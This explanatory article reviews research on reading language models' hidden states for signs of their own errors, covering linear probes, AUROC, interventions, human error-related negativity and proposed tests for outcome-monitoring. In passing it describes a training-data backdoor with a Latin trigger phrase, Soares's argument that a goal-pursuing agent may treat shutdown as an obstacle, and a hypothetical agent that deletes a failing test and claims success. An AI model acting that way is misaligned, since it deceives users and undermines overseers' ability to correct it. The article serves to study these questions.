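# Internal representations of self-generated errors in language models

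## How hidden states are read for signs of error

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its mistakes often sound as confident as its correct answers. Since about 2022, researchers have looked for traces of these mistakes in the numbers the network computes to produce each word. A small classifier that takes those numbers as input can tell many wrong answers from right ones. The traces it detects may only reflect that a question is hard, or they may be part of outcome-monitoring, a process in which the model keeps an estimate of whether its course of action is succeeding and uses that estimate in later choices.

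### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models use the decoder-only transformer design, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes in detail. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text.

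The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. In Gaperon-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model that Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, each hidden state has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

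state after layer ℓ = original embedding + update 1 + update 2 + … + update ℓ

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Whatever a layer writes into it stays there for later layers unless one of them deletes it.

Layers contain feed-forward blocks, which work on one token position at a time, and attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head reads the residual stream at the current token and all earlier ones, then writes a result into the stream at the current token. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that components can pass information across layers and positions only through the residual stream. If a model carries any record of having made an error, that record must therefore pass through the stream.

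Attention runs in one direction, so the hidden state at token 40 can depend on tokens 1 to 40 but not on later tokens, and the model cannot revise what it computed earlier. At every later token, though, the attention heads can process the earlier text again. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a reason to expect later hidden states to contain information about errors. Suppose a model has just written that the sun orbits the Earth. Text like that often goes on to call the idea an old misconception, whereas a true sentence about the Earth's orbit more often leads to the other planets. A network that predicts continuations well would therefore benefit from representing whether the sentence just finished was false.

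### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train from outside to predict a label from hidden states. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If a hidden state has only two entries, 2 and −1, and the probe has weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.1, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. If the probe predicts the label "wrong answer", its output means that this answer has about a 73% chance of being wrong. Training adjusts the probe's weights and constant until its outputs fit the labels, and does not change the language model.

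The labels come from checking answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let a model respond freely to questions with known answers, compare each response with the reference answer and record a 1 or a 0. They leave out refusals. The comparison is usually an automatic rule, and if the rule is careless, the probe can learn to detect something other than error. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that applies its layers four times to every token, and found that many answers marked wrong were solutions cut off by the token limit. On school mathematics problems, 60.6% of the answers were marked correct with a limit of 224 new tokens, compared with 94.2% of the answers that the checker could parse with a limit of 448.

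A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training answers can fit almost any pattern, including accidental ones, so its score on the training data means little. It needs to be tested on questions that are not in the training set. Splitting the answers at random does not guarantee this. If a researcher samples four answers to each question and three land in the training set, the probe may succeed on the fourth by recognising the question. Kirin reports that this kind of error inflated earlier results on the same model, and now splits the data by question.

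Others separate training and test data more strictly. Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on each topic after training it only on the other topics. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, exclude from training every logic problem that shares a logical structure with the test items. They also use only the training data to choose which layer to probe, since choosing the best of several dozen layers by test score would fit the method to the test data.

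### AUROC worked by hand

Most studies report a probe's performance as an AUROC (or AUC), which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. Suppose a probe scores five answers by how likely each is to be wrong, giving the two wrong answers 0.9 and 0.4 and the three correct ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

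Two wrong answers and three correct ones form six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 outranks all three correct answers, so three pairs are in the right order. The wrong answer at 0.4 outranks the correct answers at 0.3 and 0.1 but not the one at 0.6, which adds two more. Five of the six pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Chance ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Some researchers score correctness instead and count how often a right answer outranks a wrong one, which gives the same number.

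AUROC depends only on the order of a probe's scores, so it can be much higher than accuracy at a fixed cutoff if the scores are all too high or too low. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 on sentences written by the language model OPT-6.7b when it used the model's 28th layer. Its accuracy with a cutoff of 0.5 was only 64%, because it labeled too many sentences as true. Raising the cutoff to about 0.88 increased the accuracy to 71%.

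If the five answers above belong to five different questions, the probe may score 0.83 just by recognizing which questions are hard. Researchers can rule out this explanation by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question.

### Errors of the model's own making

A self-generated error is a mistake in text or actions that the model produced itself. A false sentence written by an experimenter is different, even if the words are identical, because the model's computation did not produce it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) notes that language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish text they sampled from text they received from someone else. The paper also reports that models of every size tested were better at sorting right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. One explanation it offers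 is that a model's own mistakes are near the limit of what it can judge. If so, good results on other people's falsehoods will overstate how well a method catches the model's own errors.

What a signal in the hidden states can represent depends on when it is read. Before the answer begins, it can only be a forecast, based on the question looking like the sort the model gets wrong. While the model is writing, the signal may reflect a conflict between continuations. Azaria and Mitchell use the example of Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. A model that has already written that the town lies in "the republic of" can no longer finish correctly, since Morocco is a kingdom, and it finishes with Niger. At that point, the model's stored information about the town and the grammar of its unfinished sentence may favor different continuations. Once the answer is complete, the signal may be an evaluation of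 the finished text. Only an evaluation concerns an outcome that already exists, although a forecast that the model kept updating as it worked could also serve to monitor an outcome.

Orgad and colleagues probed Mistral-7b-instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, at every token from the end of the question to the end of the response. The error signal was strong right after the question, faded as the response began, peaked at the tokens containing the answer, and rose somewhat again near the end. A probe's position does not establish whether it is detecting a forecast, a conflict during the answer, or an evaluation afterwards. Attention heads can still access a forecast made at the end of the question throughout the rest of the response, so a probe on the final token may be detecting that forecast.

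A test meant to show that a probe forecasts errors may also show only that it checks an existing answer. Kirin at first tested for a forecast by cutting each solution just before its final-answer line. In a later count on 510 logic questions, 56% of the usable solutions had already stated the correct conclusion before the cut, so a probe on that text could have been checking the conclusion.

### Decoding a signal and showing that the model uses it

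A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this with ELMo, an older language model. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a fixed, randomly chosen label. Nothing in the hidden states can correspond to random labels, so a probe can do well on them only by memorising which word has which. A probe with its own hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, a difference of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a difference of 26.0 points. Hewitt and Liang call this difference selectivity, and the linear probe's higher selectivity is a large part of the case for keeping probes linear.

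Even when a probe is selective, the model may not use the information the probe finds. Villuri and colleagues, citing Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing, warn that "decodability is not use". For example, hidden states surely reflect whether a question contains rare names, and models probably get more of those questions wrong. A probe could then predict errors from the rare names even if no later layer used them as a sign of error.

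To find out whether a signal does any work, researchers have to change it and watch the output. In steering they add a multiple of a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model generates, often the direction that a probe has found. Activation patching copies hidden states from one run into another. It takes three runs: a clean one on the input of interest, a corrupt one in which the researchers have spoiled part of the input, and a patched one that repeats the corrupt run except for a single hidden state or component output, which they take from the clean run. With some measure of the output, such as the gap between the scores of two possible answers, the effect of the patch is

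recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

If the gap is 8 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupt run and 2 in the patched run, recovery is 6/12, which means the copied piece restores half of the difference.

Interventions and probes can disagree. Kulumba and colleagues studied a backdoor, a Latin phrase planted in Gaperon-8B's training data that makes the model switch from English to French. Probes that had learned to tell French from English classified the hidden states as English through most of the middle and later layers. Yet when the researchers corrupted the last token position at any layer, the switch to French failed. So the model can depend on a signal that a reasonable probe misses, and a failed error probe does not prove that there is no error signal. (The result is a little less clean than it sounds, since the corruption also hurt the model's other abilities.)

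Kirin found that a probe could predict success on logic questions from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appeared, with an AUROC of 0.758. But steering Ouro-RLTT along directions taken from probes did not improve its answers. Kirin limits this negative result to the methods and magnitudes tried, and adds that the study gives no evidence that the model uses the signal.

### The studies of 2022 and 2023

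Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models of up to 52 billion parameters can tell what they know. In one procedure, the model proposed an answer and then judged it, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to "True". Answers it gave a probability above 50% were right far more often than the rest. In another procedure, they trained the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864. Trained only on trivia, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.606 on completing passages from stories.

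The training altered the whole model, so this method is not a probe in the strict sense. The numbers measure what a model can learn to predict about itself, not what its hidden states contained before training. Kadavath and colleagues concede that the model may have learned how hard questions are in general. When they compared two models of similar ability with different training data, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

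Asking a model whether it knows something can also produce wrong answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) includes a case in which a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous kind of coal, then denied knowing the answer when "Do you know the answer?" was added before the same question.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without both the model's word and human labels. They attached "Yes" and then "No" to each question, recorded the hidden states for both versions, and subtracted the average of each group so that the bare difference between the two words dropped out. They then looked for a linear probe whose probabilities for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, made this quantity small:

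(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The second keeps the method from assigning 50% to everything. Across ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its hidden states held up. However, any property that splits the questions into two groups can satisfy the formula as well as truth does, if the hidden states encode it, so the method may find whichever property is most prominent.

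Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the hidden states of models reading 6,084 labeled true and false statements on six topics. They made most of the statements by filling in a sentence with the right or wrong entry from a table. On topics left out of training, accuracy at each model's best layer averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7b. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples, did little better than guessing. The models had not written any of these statements themselves. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, accuracy at the same layer was 60%. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the generated sentences were vaguer, and so harder to call true or false at all, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the drop occurred because the model was reading its own text.

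Later work has moved towards the model's own outputs. Orgad and colleagues list Burns and colleagues and Azaria and Mitchell among those who probed text the model had not generated. Orgad and colleagues' own experiments cover four models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and ten datasets, and every label refers to an answer that the model under study had just given.

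## What would count as monitoring an outcome

Outcome-monitoring requires both an estimate of success and later choices that depend on it. A gambler who follows the odds after placing a bet has an estimate but nothing left to decide. A moth that turns whenever it hits a window is presumably not estimating whether it is getting out. The definition does not require awareness or a particular form of estimate.

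A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files over many steps. If an agent changes a function, runs a test that fails, and then runs the test again, the log looks the same under two different explanations. The failure may have lowered the agent's estimate that the change works, and a second run would show whether the failure was a fluke. Or the agent's training data may have included thousands of sessions in which programmers reran failed tests, and the word "FAILED" is enough to trigger the same command.

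### Steering and routine

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) gives a reason to care which of these is happening. Anyone carrying out a long task will meet obstacles they did not foresee. A system that switches to a new target at each obstacle will not reliably reach its original one, so a system that succeeds must keep returning to some target despite the obstacles. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to describe it as having a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

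Soares adds that the target need not be the one the system was trained on. Evolution, for example, selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented birth control. An agent that is very good at getting around obstacles and is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. If that is right, its overseers would want to know which outcomes it is tracking before its actions reveal them.

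Several people disagreed in the comments on Soares's post. One pointed out that a system can be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X, since a different prompt would have it working just as well towards Y. Another noted that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing if its opponent flips the board over. A defender repeated Soares's earlier argument that reality is too chaotic to plan fully in advance, so the reasoning has to continue as events unfold. The reply was that someone could ask the system the same question again after each event. One commenter suspected that behaviourist wanting was the wrong property to study, because it depends more on how a system is connected to the world than on its underlying thinking. This concern is also a good reason to look at hidden states.

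A further difficulty is that learned routines can produce the same recoveries as steering. One human example comes from the antisaccade task, in which a target appears on one side of a screen and the participant must look to the other. *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* reports that its 14 participants noticed only about half of their errors. Their eyes went on to the correct place after 93.1% of the errors they didn't notice, compared with 63.5% of those they did. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) describes key-pressing experiments in which some corrections came within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the error. That is probably too fast for a person to detect a mistake and then respond to it. More likely, the person had started two responses in quick succession.

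So a recovery is weak evidence that anything registered the failure. Soares's argument is more convincing for kinds of obstacles that are new to the system, because no stored routine would fit them. But outsiders will find it hard to know which obstacles are new to a language model, since its training data may well contain something close to the failing test and the fix.

### Comparators

Control theory, the engineering study of systems that regulate themselves, offers a simple design for monitoring. A heater on a timer is an open-loop system: it runs for an hour whatever the temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the result and subtracting it from the target:

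error = target − measured result

If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the error is 3 and the heater stays on. The part that does the subtraction is called the comparator. *Cognitive Control* (Badre, 2024), a review of how people keep their behaviour in line with their goals, describes human control as partly closed-loop in this way. People track their actions, errors, effort and rewards, and adjust what they do next.

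A closed loop is consistent with both explanations of the coding agent. Even if "FAILED" triggers a rerun by habit, the result of the agent's last action still determines its next one. Badre makes a similar point about habits in people. A goalkeeper's trained dive is automatic, but it still depends on the incoming ball.

The size of the gap can also mislead. Suppose the agent's target is zero failing tests. Renaming a function that forty files use may break every test for a few minutes even though the work is going to plan, while a single failing test may be impossible to fix because it needs a password that the agent cannot get. A comparator measures the distance to the goal, but monitoring an outcome requires a forecast of whether the agent will get there. In reinforcement learning, this forecast is called value.

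### Why one signal cannot find its own mistake

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, ask what a system needs in order to conclude that it has just made an error. In their simplest case, a person has to decide whether something is moving left or right. The person's evidence is a single noisy number, X, which averages +1 when the motion is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. The person answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the two directions are equally common, about 84% of the answers are correct, and Bayes' rule gives

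P(right | X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X))

The person answers "right" when X = 0.3 and "left" when X = −0.3, both with a confidence of 0.65. As X approaches zero, confidence falls to 0.5 but never goes below it, because any evidence that made "left" more likely would also have changed the answer to "left". In this model, which Fleming and Daw call first-order, a person can be unsure but can't think that the other answer was better.

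More evidence can remove this limit. Suppose a second, independent reading of −1.1 arrives just after the person has answered "right". The two readings add up to −0.8, and the probability that the motion was to the right is now 1 / (1 + e^1.6), or about 0.17, so the person can tell that the answer was probably wrong. Fleming and Daw call this kind of model postdecisional.

The second-order model is more general. One internal reading drives the choice, and another, partly separate reading drives the confidence. The part of the model that rates the choice cannot access the first reading, so it evaluates the choice much as it would someone else's, using the second reading and the choice itself. Suppose the choice is "right", the two readings are unrelated, and the second is −1.1. That reading alone favours "left" by 9 to 1. But the decision-maker is correct 84% of the time, so its choice of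 "right" favours "right" by about 5.3 to 1. Combining the two gives a confidence of about 0.37 that "right" was correct. This indicates a likely error, though less strongly than the second reading alone would.

If the two readings become perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the second-order model reduces to the first-order one and can no longer detect errors. The second-order model also predicts that making a choice helps people judge it, because the choice is itself evidence. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment in which people's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better when given after the decision than before it.

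*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. It treats the probabilities of the answer's tokens as the first-order signal and looks for a second signal in Gemma 3 27B at the line break just after the answer. The comparison works best under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most probable token. If the program samples instead, it sometimes picks a token that the model rated below another, and the same probabilities that produced the choice can then mark it as doubtful. Even greedy decoding only picks the best token at each step, which may not produce the most probable answer overall. And because the model runs all its layers again for every new token, it can always do some postdecisional processing. The limit therefore applies to the probabilities behind one choice, not to everything a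 model might compute later.

The coding agent's 55% probability on the rerun command means that other commands were close competitors, but it doesn't measure how likely the agent's change is to work.

### The error-related negativity

Researchers have studied a possible signal of this kind in people since about 1990. In a typical experiment, participants see a row of letters such as SSHSS and press one key if the middle letter is H and another if it is S. The outer letters draw them towards the wrong key. Electrodes on the scalp record voltage, and because a single trial is noisy, researchers line up many trials at the moment of the key press and average them. After wrong presses, the average shows a negative dip over the front and centre of the head, called the error-related negativity or ERN. It peaks before anyone has told the participant that the answer was wrong. Holroyd and Coles (2002),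 in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, put the peak about 80 milliseconds after the response begins, and Yeung and colleagues put it at about 100. Both trace the ERN to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the frontal lobes.

The ERN can appear even when people do not notice their error. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes antisaccade experiments in which participants corrected all of their errors but noticed only half. The ERN was the same size whether or not they noticed, while a later positive wave, the error positivity, appeared reliably only when they did. But *Error awareness and the insula*, a review, cites later studies in which the ERN was smaller when people were less likely to notice the error. *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier,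 2013) points out that researchers have been able to sort errors into noticed and unnoticed only by asking participants.

People can also notice errors without an ERN. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) completely hid the middle letter on a third of trials. They had told participants that the answer matching the outer letters was always wrong, so participants could know they had made an error without knowing the right answer. The 21 participants who were good at this caught 81.6% of such errors. On those trials the error positivity appeared, but there was no ERN compared with correct answers to briefly visible letters. There was a small difference compared with correct answers to letters shown for longer, which Dumsky and colleagues attribute to the choice of baseline. In an earlier study, *Impaired rapid error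 monitoring but intact error signaling*, Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015) found that seven patients with damage to the front of the anterior cingulate cortex could still report their errors, even though their rapid response to errors was impaired.

Researchers still disagree about what the ERN measures. The oldest account is that it comes from a comparator that detects a mismatch between the response a person made and the correct one. Yeung and colleagues argue that it reflects conflict between two incompatible responses that are active at once. People often press a key before they have finished processing the letters. As processing continues after a wrong press, the correct response becomes active and competes with the one they just made.

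Yeung and colleagues built a neural network model of the letter task and added a detector that signalled an error whenever conflict after the response passed a threshold. When the detector measured conflict straight away, one threshold caught 75% of errors and gave false alarms on only 4.5% of correct responses. Correct responses were ten times as common as errors, so in 1,000 trials the detector would give 68 true alarms and 41 false ones, and only 62% of its alarms would be right. Waiting a few processing cycles let the ordinary conflict on correct trials die down. The best threshold in the condition that emphasised accuracy then caught 95% of errors, and fewer than 3% of its alarms were false. Nothing in the model compared the response with the right answer or evaluated its accuracy. A signal can therefore predict errors very well without representing error, as a probe that picked up on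 rare names would.

Holroyd and Coles instead connect the ERN to reward learning. When a monkey is learning a task, its dopamine neurons fire when the reward arrives. Once it has learned the task, they fire at the cue that predicts the reward, and their firing drops if the reward fails to come. This firing pattern resembles a temporal-difference error, the change in expected success from one step to the next. Holroyd and Coles propose that the ERN occurs when a dopamine signal indicates that events are worse than expected, and that the anterior cingulate cortex uses the signal to improve performance. Their proposal is supported by a similar dip that occurs when people try to press a button after one second and then learn that they mistimed it. That feedback comes well after the response, so the process that caused the error cannot be producing the dip. Yeung and colleagues restrict their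 account to the dip that follows the response itself. *Motor oscillations reveal new correlates of error processing in the human brain*, a more recent study, still lists mismatch, conflict and worse-than-expected outcomes as competing explanations.

The dispute also applies to the coding agent. A conflict signal would rise when the agent is almost equally inclined to rerun the test and to edit the file, even if the task is going well. A reward-learning signal would fall when the chance of success falls, even if the next command is obvious. Suppose the agent learns that the server it needs has shut down permanently and that its instructions are to stop and report. There is little conflict over what to do next, but the original task has clearly failed.

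### Five tests for a language model

These distinctions lead to five tests for an error signal in a language model. Passing one does not guarantee passing the others.

1. **The signal must concern this run and not only the task.** Suppose an agent attempts an easy bug ten times and succeeds nine times, then attempts a hard bug ten times and succeeds once. A score that only identifies which bug the agent is working on has an AUROC of 0.90 across all twenty runs. Among runs on the same bug it has only 0.5. To pass, the signal must separate the failed runs from the successful ones within each bug.

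2. **It must add to what the text and output probabilities reveal.** If the log contains "2 tests failed", a probe may detect nothing more than those words. Researchers can check by predicting the outcome from the text and the output probabilities, then seeing whether hidden states improve the prediction. A model could fail this test and still monitor its outcome, if its estimate relied entirely on information that any reader of the log would have. But the hidden states would then be of little extra use as a measure.

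3. **It must follow the outcome, and not approval or the model's own verdict.** These usually agree, so the informative cases are those in which they come apart. The agent may delete the failing test, announce that the bug is fixed and receive the user's thanks. A signal of success at the assigned task should stay low. Kumaran and colleagues train some of their probes on Gemma's yes-or-no verdict about its answer, and such a probe could be very accurate at predicting verdicts that are wrong. Soares's point about unintended targets complicates the test. If the signal goes up when the test disappears, the agent may be monitoring an outcome after all, only a different one: a log without failures.

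4. **It must change when events change the prospects.** Suppose the agent's change has an 80% chance of being correct. If the test always passes for correct code, one failure means that the change is wrong. If the agent has read that the test fails at random one time in three, and wrong code always fails it, a failure lowers the chance to about 57% and a second failure lowers it to about 31%. The log shows the same word, "FAILED", in both cases. A routine that the word triggers has no reason to treat them differently, but an estimate of success should.

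5. **It must affect later choices.** This is part of the definition, and testing it takes an intervention such as steering. If the signal matters, an agent steered towards a lower estimate should check its work more, try another approach or give up sooner. The human evidence is mostly correlational. People usually respond more slowly after an error, and *Rapid adaptive adjustments of selective attention following errors* reports that the size of the ERN on a single trial is related to how attention shifts afterwards. In the antisaccade work that Yeung and Summerfield review, on the other hand, people adjusted only after errors they had noticed.

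To apply these tests to agents, researchers have to decide which outcome they mean and when in the run to measure it. Yeung and Summerfield point out that theories of human error monitoring mostly concern single decisions with a clear end, such as a key press, whereas everyday actions are continuous and serve larger goals. The same is true of a coding session. Running a test that fails can be a mistake in itself, a sensible way to find a bug, or a small setback in a project that is going well.

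### Three senses of "independent of behaviour"

Researchers may want a measure that does not depend on what a model does or says, but this can mean three things.

In the weakest sense, a signal is independent of behaviour if researchers can read it when the behaviour gives no sign of the error. If an agent keeps editing files without comment, researchers can still read its hidden states at every token. The error-related negativity (ERN) after an unnoticed error is independent in this sense, since researchers can record it even though the person reports nothing.

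No signal in the hidden states can literally meet the stronger requirement that nobody could derive it from the text. A model's weights are fixed after training, so anyone with the weights and the text it has processed can compute its hidden states, apart from small rounding differences. Researchers can instead show that a particular reader, such as another language model, predicts the outcome less well from the text than a probe does from the hidden states, though a better reader might do as well as the probe.

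The third sense concerns calibration. A signal is calibrated if, among runs in which it reads 0.7, about 70% succeed. Apart from label-free methods such as that of Burns and colleagues, probes learn this scale from labels for right and wrong answers, and those labels come from the model's behaviour. An experimenter could instead change a run's chance of success directly, by deleting or restoring a file the agent needs, and label the hidden states by what happened to the file. Such labels show whether the chance rose or fell, but not by how much. To get a percentage, the experimenter would have to continue many runs from that point and count the successes, which would again depend on the model's behaviour.

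## Probes on finished answers and on steps of reasoning

Researchers have trained probes on many kinds of answers and reasoning steps, from trivia and three-digit sums to long competition problems. A high score shows only that an error signal is decodable. The probe may be detecting hard questions, or something that the text or the output probabilities reveal just as well. The model also may not use the signal. The plausibility of these alternatives depends on the task and on where in the response the probe is applied.

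### The tokens that carry the answer

If a model writes that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city, only the word "Hartford" decides whether the answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues call such words the exact answer tokens, and had an instruction-tuned language model locate them in each response. They then trained linear probes at several positions, using validation data to pick the best layer for each. As a baseline they took the lowest logit among the answer tokens (a logit is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability). For two instruction-tuned models, the AUROCs were:

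| Signal | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Probe at last token of response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Lowest logit in the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The forecast at the end of the question is already well above chance. Its accuracy rises at the answer tokens, which shows that the answer adds information. Some of that information could still be about the question's difficulty, since an obscure name in the answer suggests that the question was obscure.

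A probe that detects a general signal of failure should work on new kinds of task. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of their ten datasets and tested it on another, most of the AUROCs were above 0.5. But they counted a score of 0.4 as 0.6, because a reversed signal is still informative, and this raises even a useless probe's score slightly above chance. The answer-token logit, which needs no training, also usually did about as well as the transferred probe. The clear exceptions were pairs of datasets that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets of common-sense problems. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one. That conclusion may be too strong, because a probe uses whatever cues work best on its training set, and these may be specific to that set even if a more general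 signal is also present. Still, the result is evidence against a single, easily readable estimate of success in these models.

Another of their experiments suggests that the probes detect inconsistent answers better than repeated mistakes. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. A probe on the hidden states of one ordinary response predicted whether the model would give more than ten different answers, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90 across four models. It was much worse at predicting whether the model would give the same wrong answer at least half the time, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.67.

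Orgad and colleagues also had the probe choose among the same 30 answers to each question and compared its choice with the model's default answer. On questions that Mistral 7B mostly got right, using the probe's choice improved accuracy little. On questions where the model was usually wrong but sometimes right, or was split between a right and a wrong answer, it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases. A question's difficulty cannot explain which of its answers the probe chooses, so in this test the probe must be responding to the answers themselves.

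Orgad and colleagues describe this as a model that encodes the correct answer while repeatedly generating an incorrect one. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the hidden states differ between right and wrong answers once those answers exist, because the probe rated a correct answer after the model had written it. This does not establish whether the hidden states contain the right answer while the model is writing the wrong one, which the arithmetic experiments below address more directly.

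### Two routes to the signal

The output of a probe at the answer token could depend on how well the answer fits the question, or on the answer alone. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tried to separate these possibilities in 12 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. They trained a linear probe, then blocked later tokens from attending to the words that name the question's subject and the property asked about, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", in every layer up to the one the probe reads. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's output and answer-anchored if it didn't.

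A verdict near the cutoff will flip after a tiny change, so this rule could produce two groups even if there were only one mechanism. Luo and colleagues have other evidence, though. Before applying the rule, they had measured how strongly the probe's loss depended on attention from the answer to the question, and the scores fell into two clusters, one of them close to zero. Two further interventions gave results consistent with the split:

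- They replaced the subject of the question with the subject of another question, using only cases in which the original answer was correct. The probe should now report an error if it relies on the question. Its verdict flipped much more often in the question-anchored cases.
- They deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's output shifted substantially in the question-anchored cases and hardly moved in the answer-anchored ones.

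Blocking randomly chosen words of the question had far less effect than blocking the important ones, so general disruption is not a good explanation.

The dominant route depends on what the model has learned. Question-anchored cases had higher accuracy and tended to involve well-known people and places, while answer-anchored cases tended to involve rare ones. It seems that when a model has stored the relevant fact, its hidden states reflect whether the answer matches the question, and that otherwise the probe must rely on the answer's own features.

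This matters for outcome-monitoring because "Columbia" is correct if the question asks for the capital of South Carolina but wrong if it asks for the capital of Georgia. A signal that remains when the question is removed cannot be a check on whether the answer is correct for that question. It might be a check on other claims in the response, such as a description of the city and its buildings, or it might reflect features that guesses tend to share. Only the question-anchored signal looks like an evaluation of the answer against the question, and it is weakest for the obscure facts that models most often get wrong.

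A second probe could predict from the hidden states which route a case would take, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.93 in three of the models. Luo and colleagues call this self-awareness, but the routes correlate with the subject's fame, so the probe may only be detecting fame. Either way, the distinction is useful in practice. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.70, a pair of probes specialised for the two routes reached 0.75, and a method that also adjusted the attention between answer and question reached 0.79. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.53.

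### Reading the whole response

The probes described so far each read a single token. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built Gnosis, a small network (about 5 million parameters) that takes as input the final-layer hidden states of the entire prompt and response and the attention patterns of every head in every layer. It shrinks both to a fixed size, summarises each, and combines the summaries into one probability that the answer is correct. The training labels come from comparing the model's final answers with reference answers on about 14,000 competition math problems and 40,000 trivia questions.

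On answers from Qwen3-1.7B, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 for competition math, 0.87 for trivia and 0.80 for MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions it had not trained on. A probe that read only the final answer token scored 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69. Ghasemabadi and Niu infer that correctness is a property of the whole generation rather than of the last token. However, Gnosis is the larger network and could fit more patterns of any kind, and a pooled comparison cannot show whether the additional patterns concern errors or hard questions. On trivia, Gnosis performed nearly as well with hidden states alone, while attention patterns helped more on long reasoning.

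Gnosis compares well with much larger outside judges, though not in every case. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging the same answers, scored slightly higher than Gnosis on trivia answers from Qwen3-1.7B (0.90 against 0.87) and clearly higher on math answers from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI (0.92 against 0.85). But Gnosis scored higher on trivia answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct (0.86 against 0.75).

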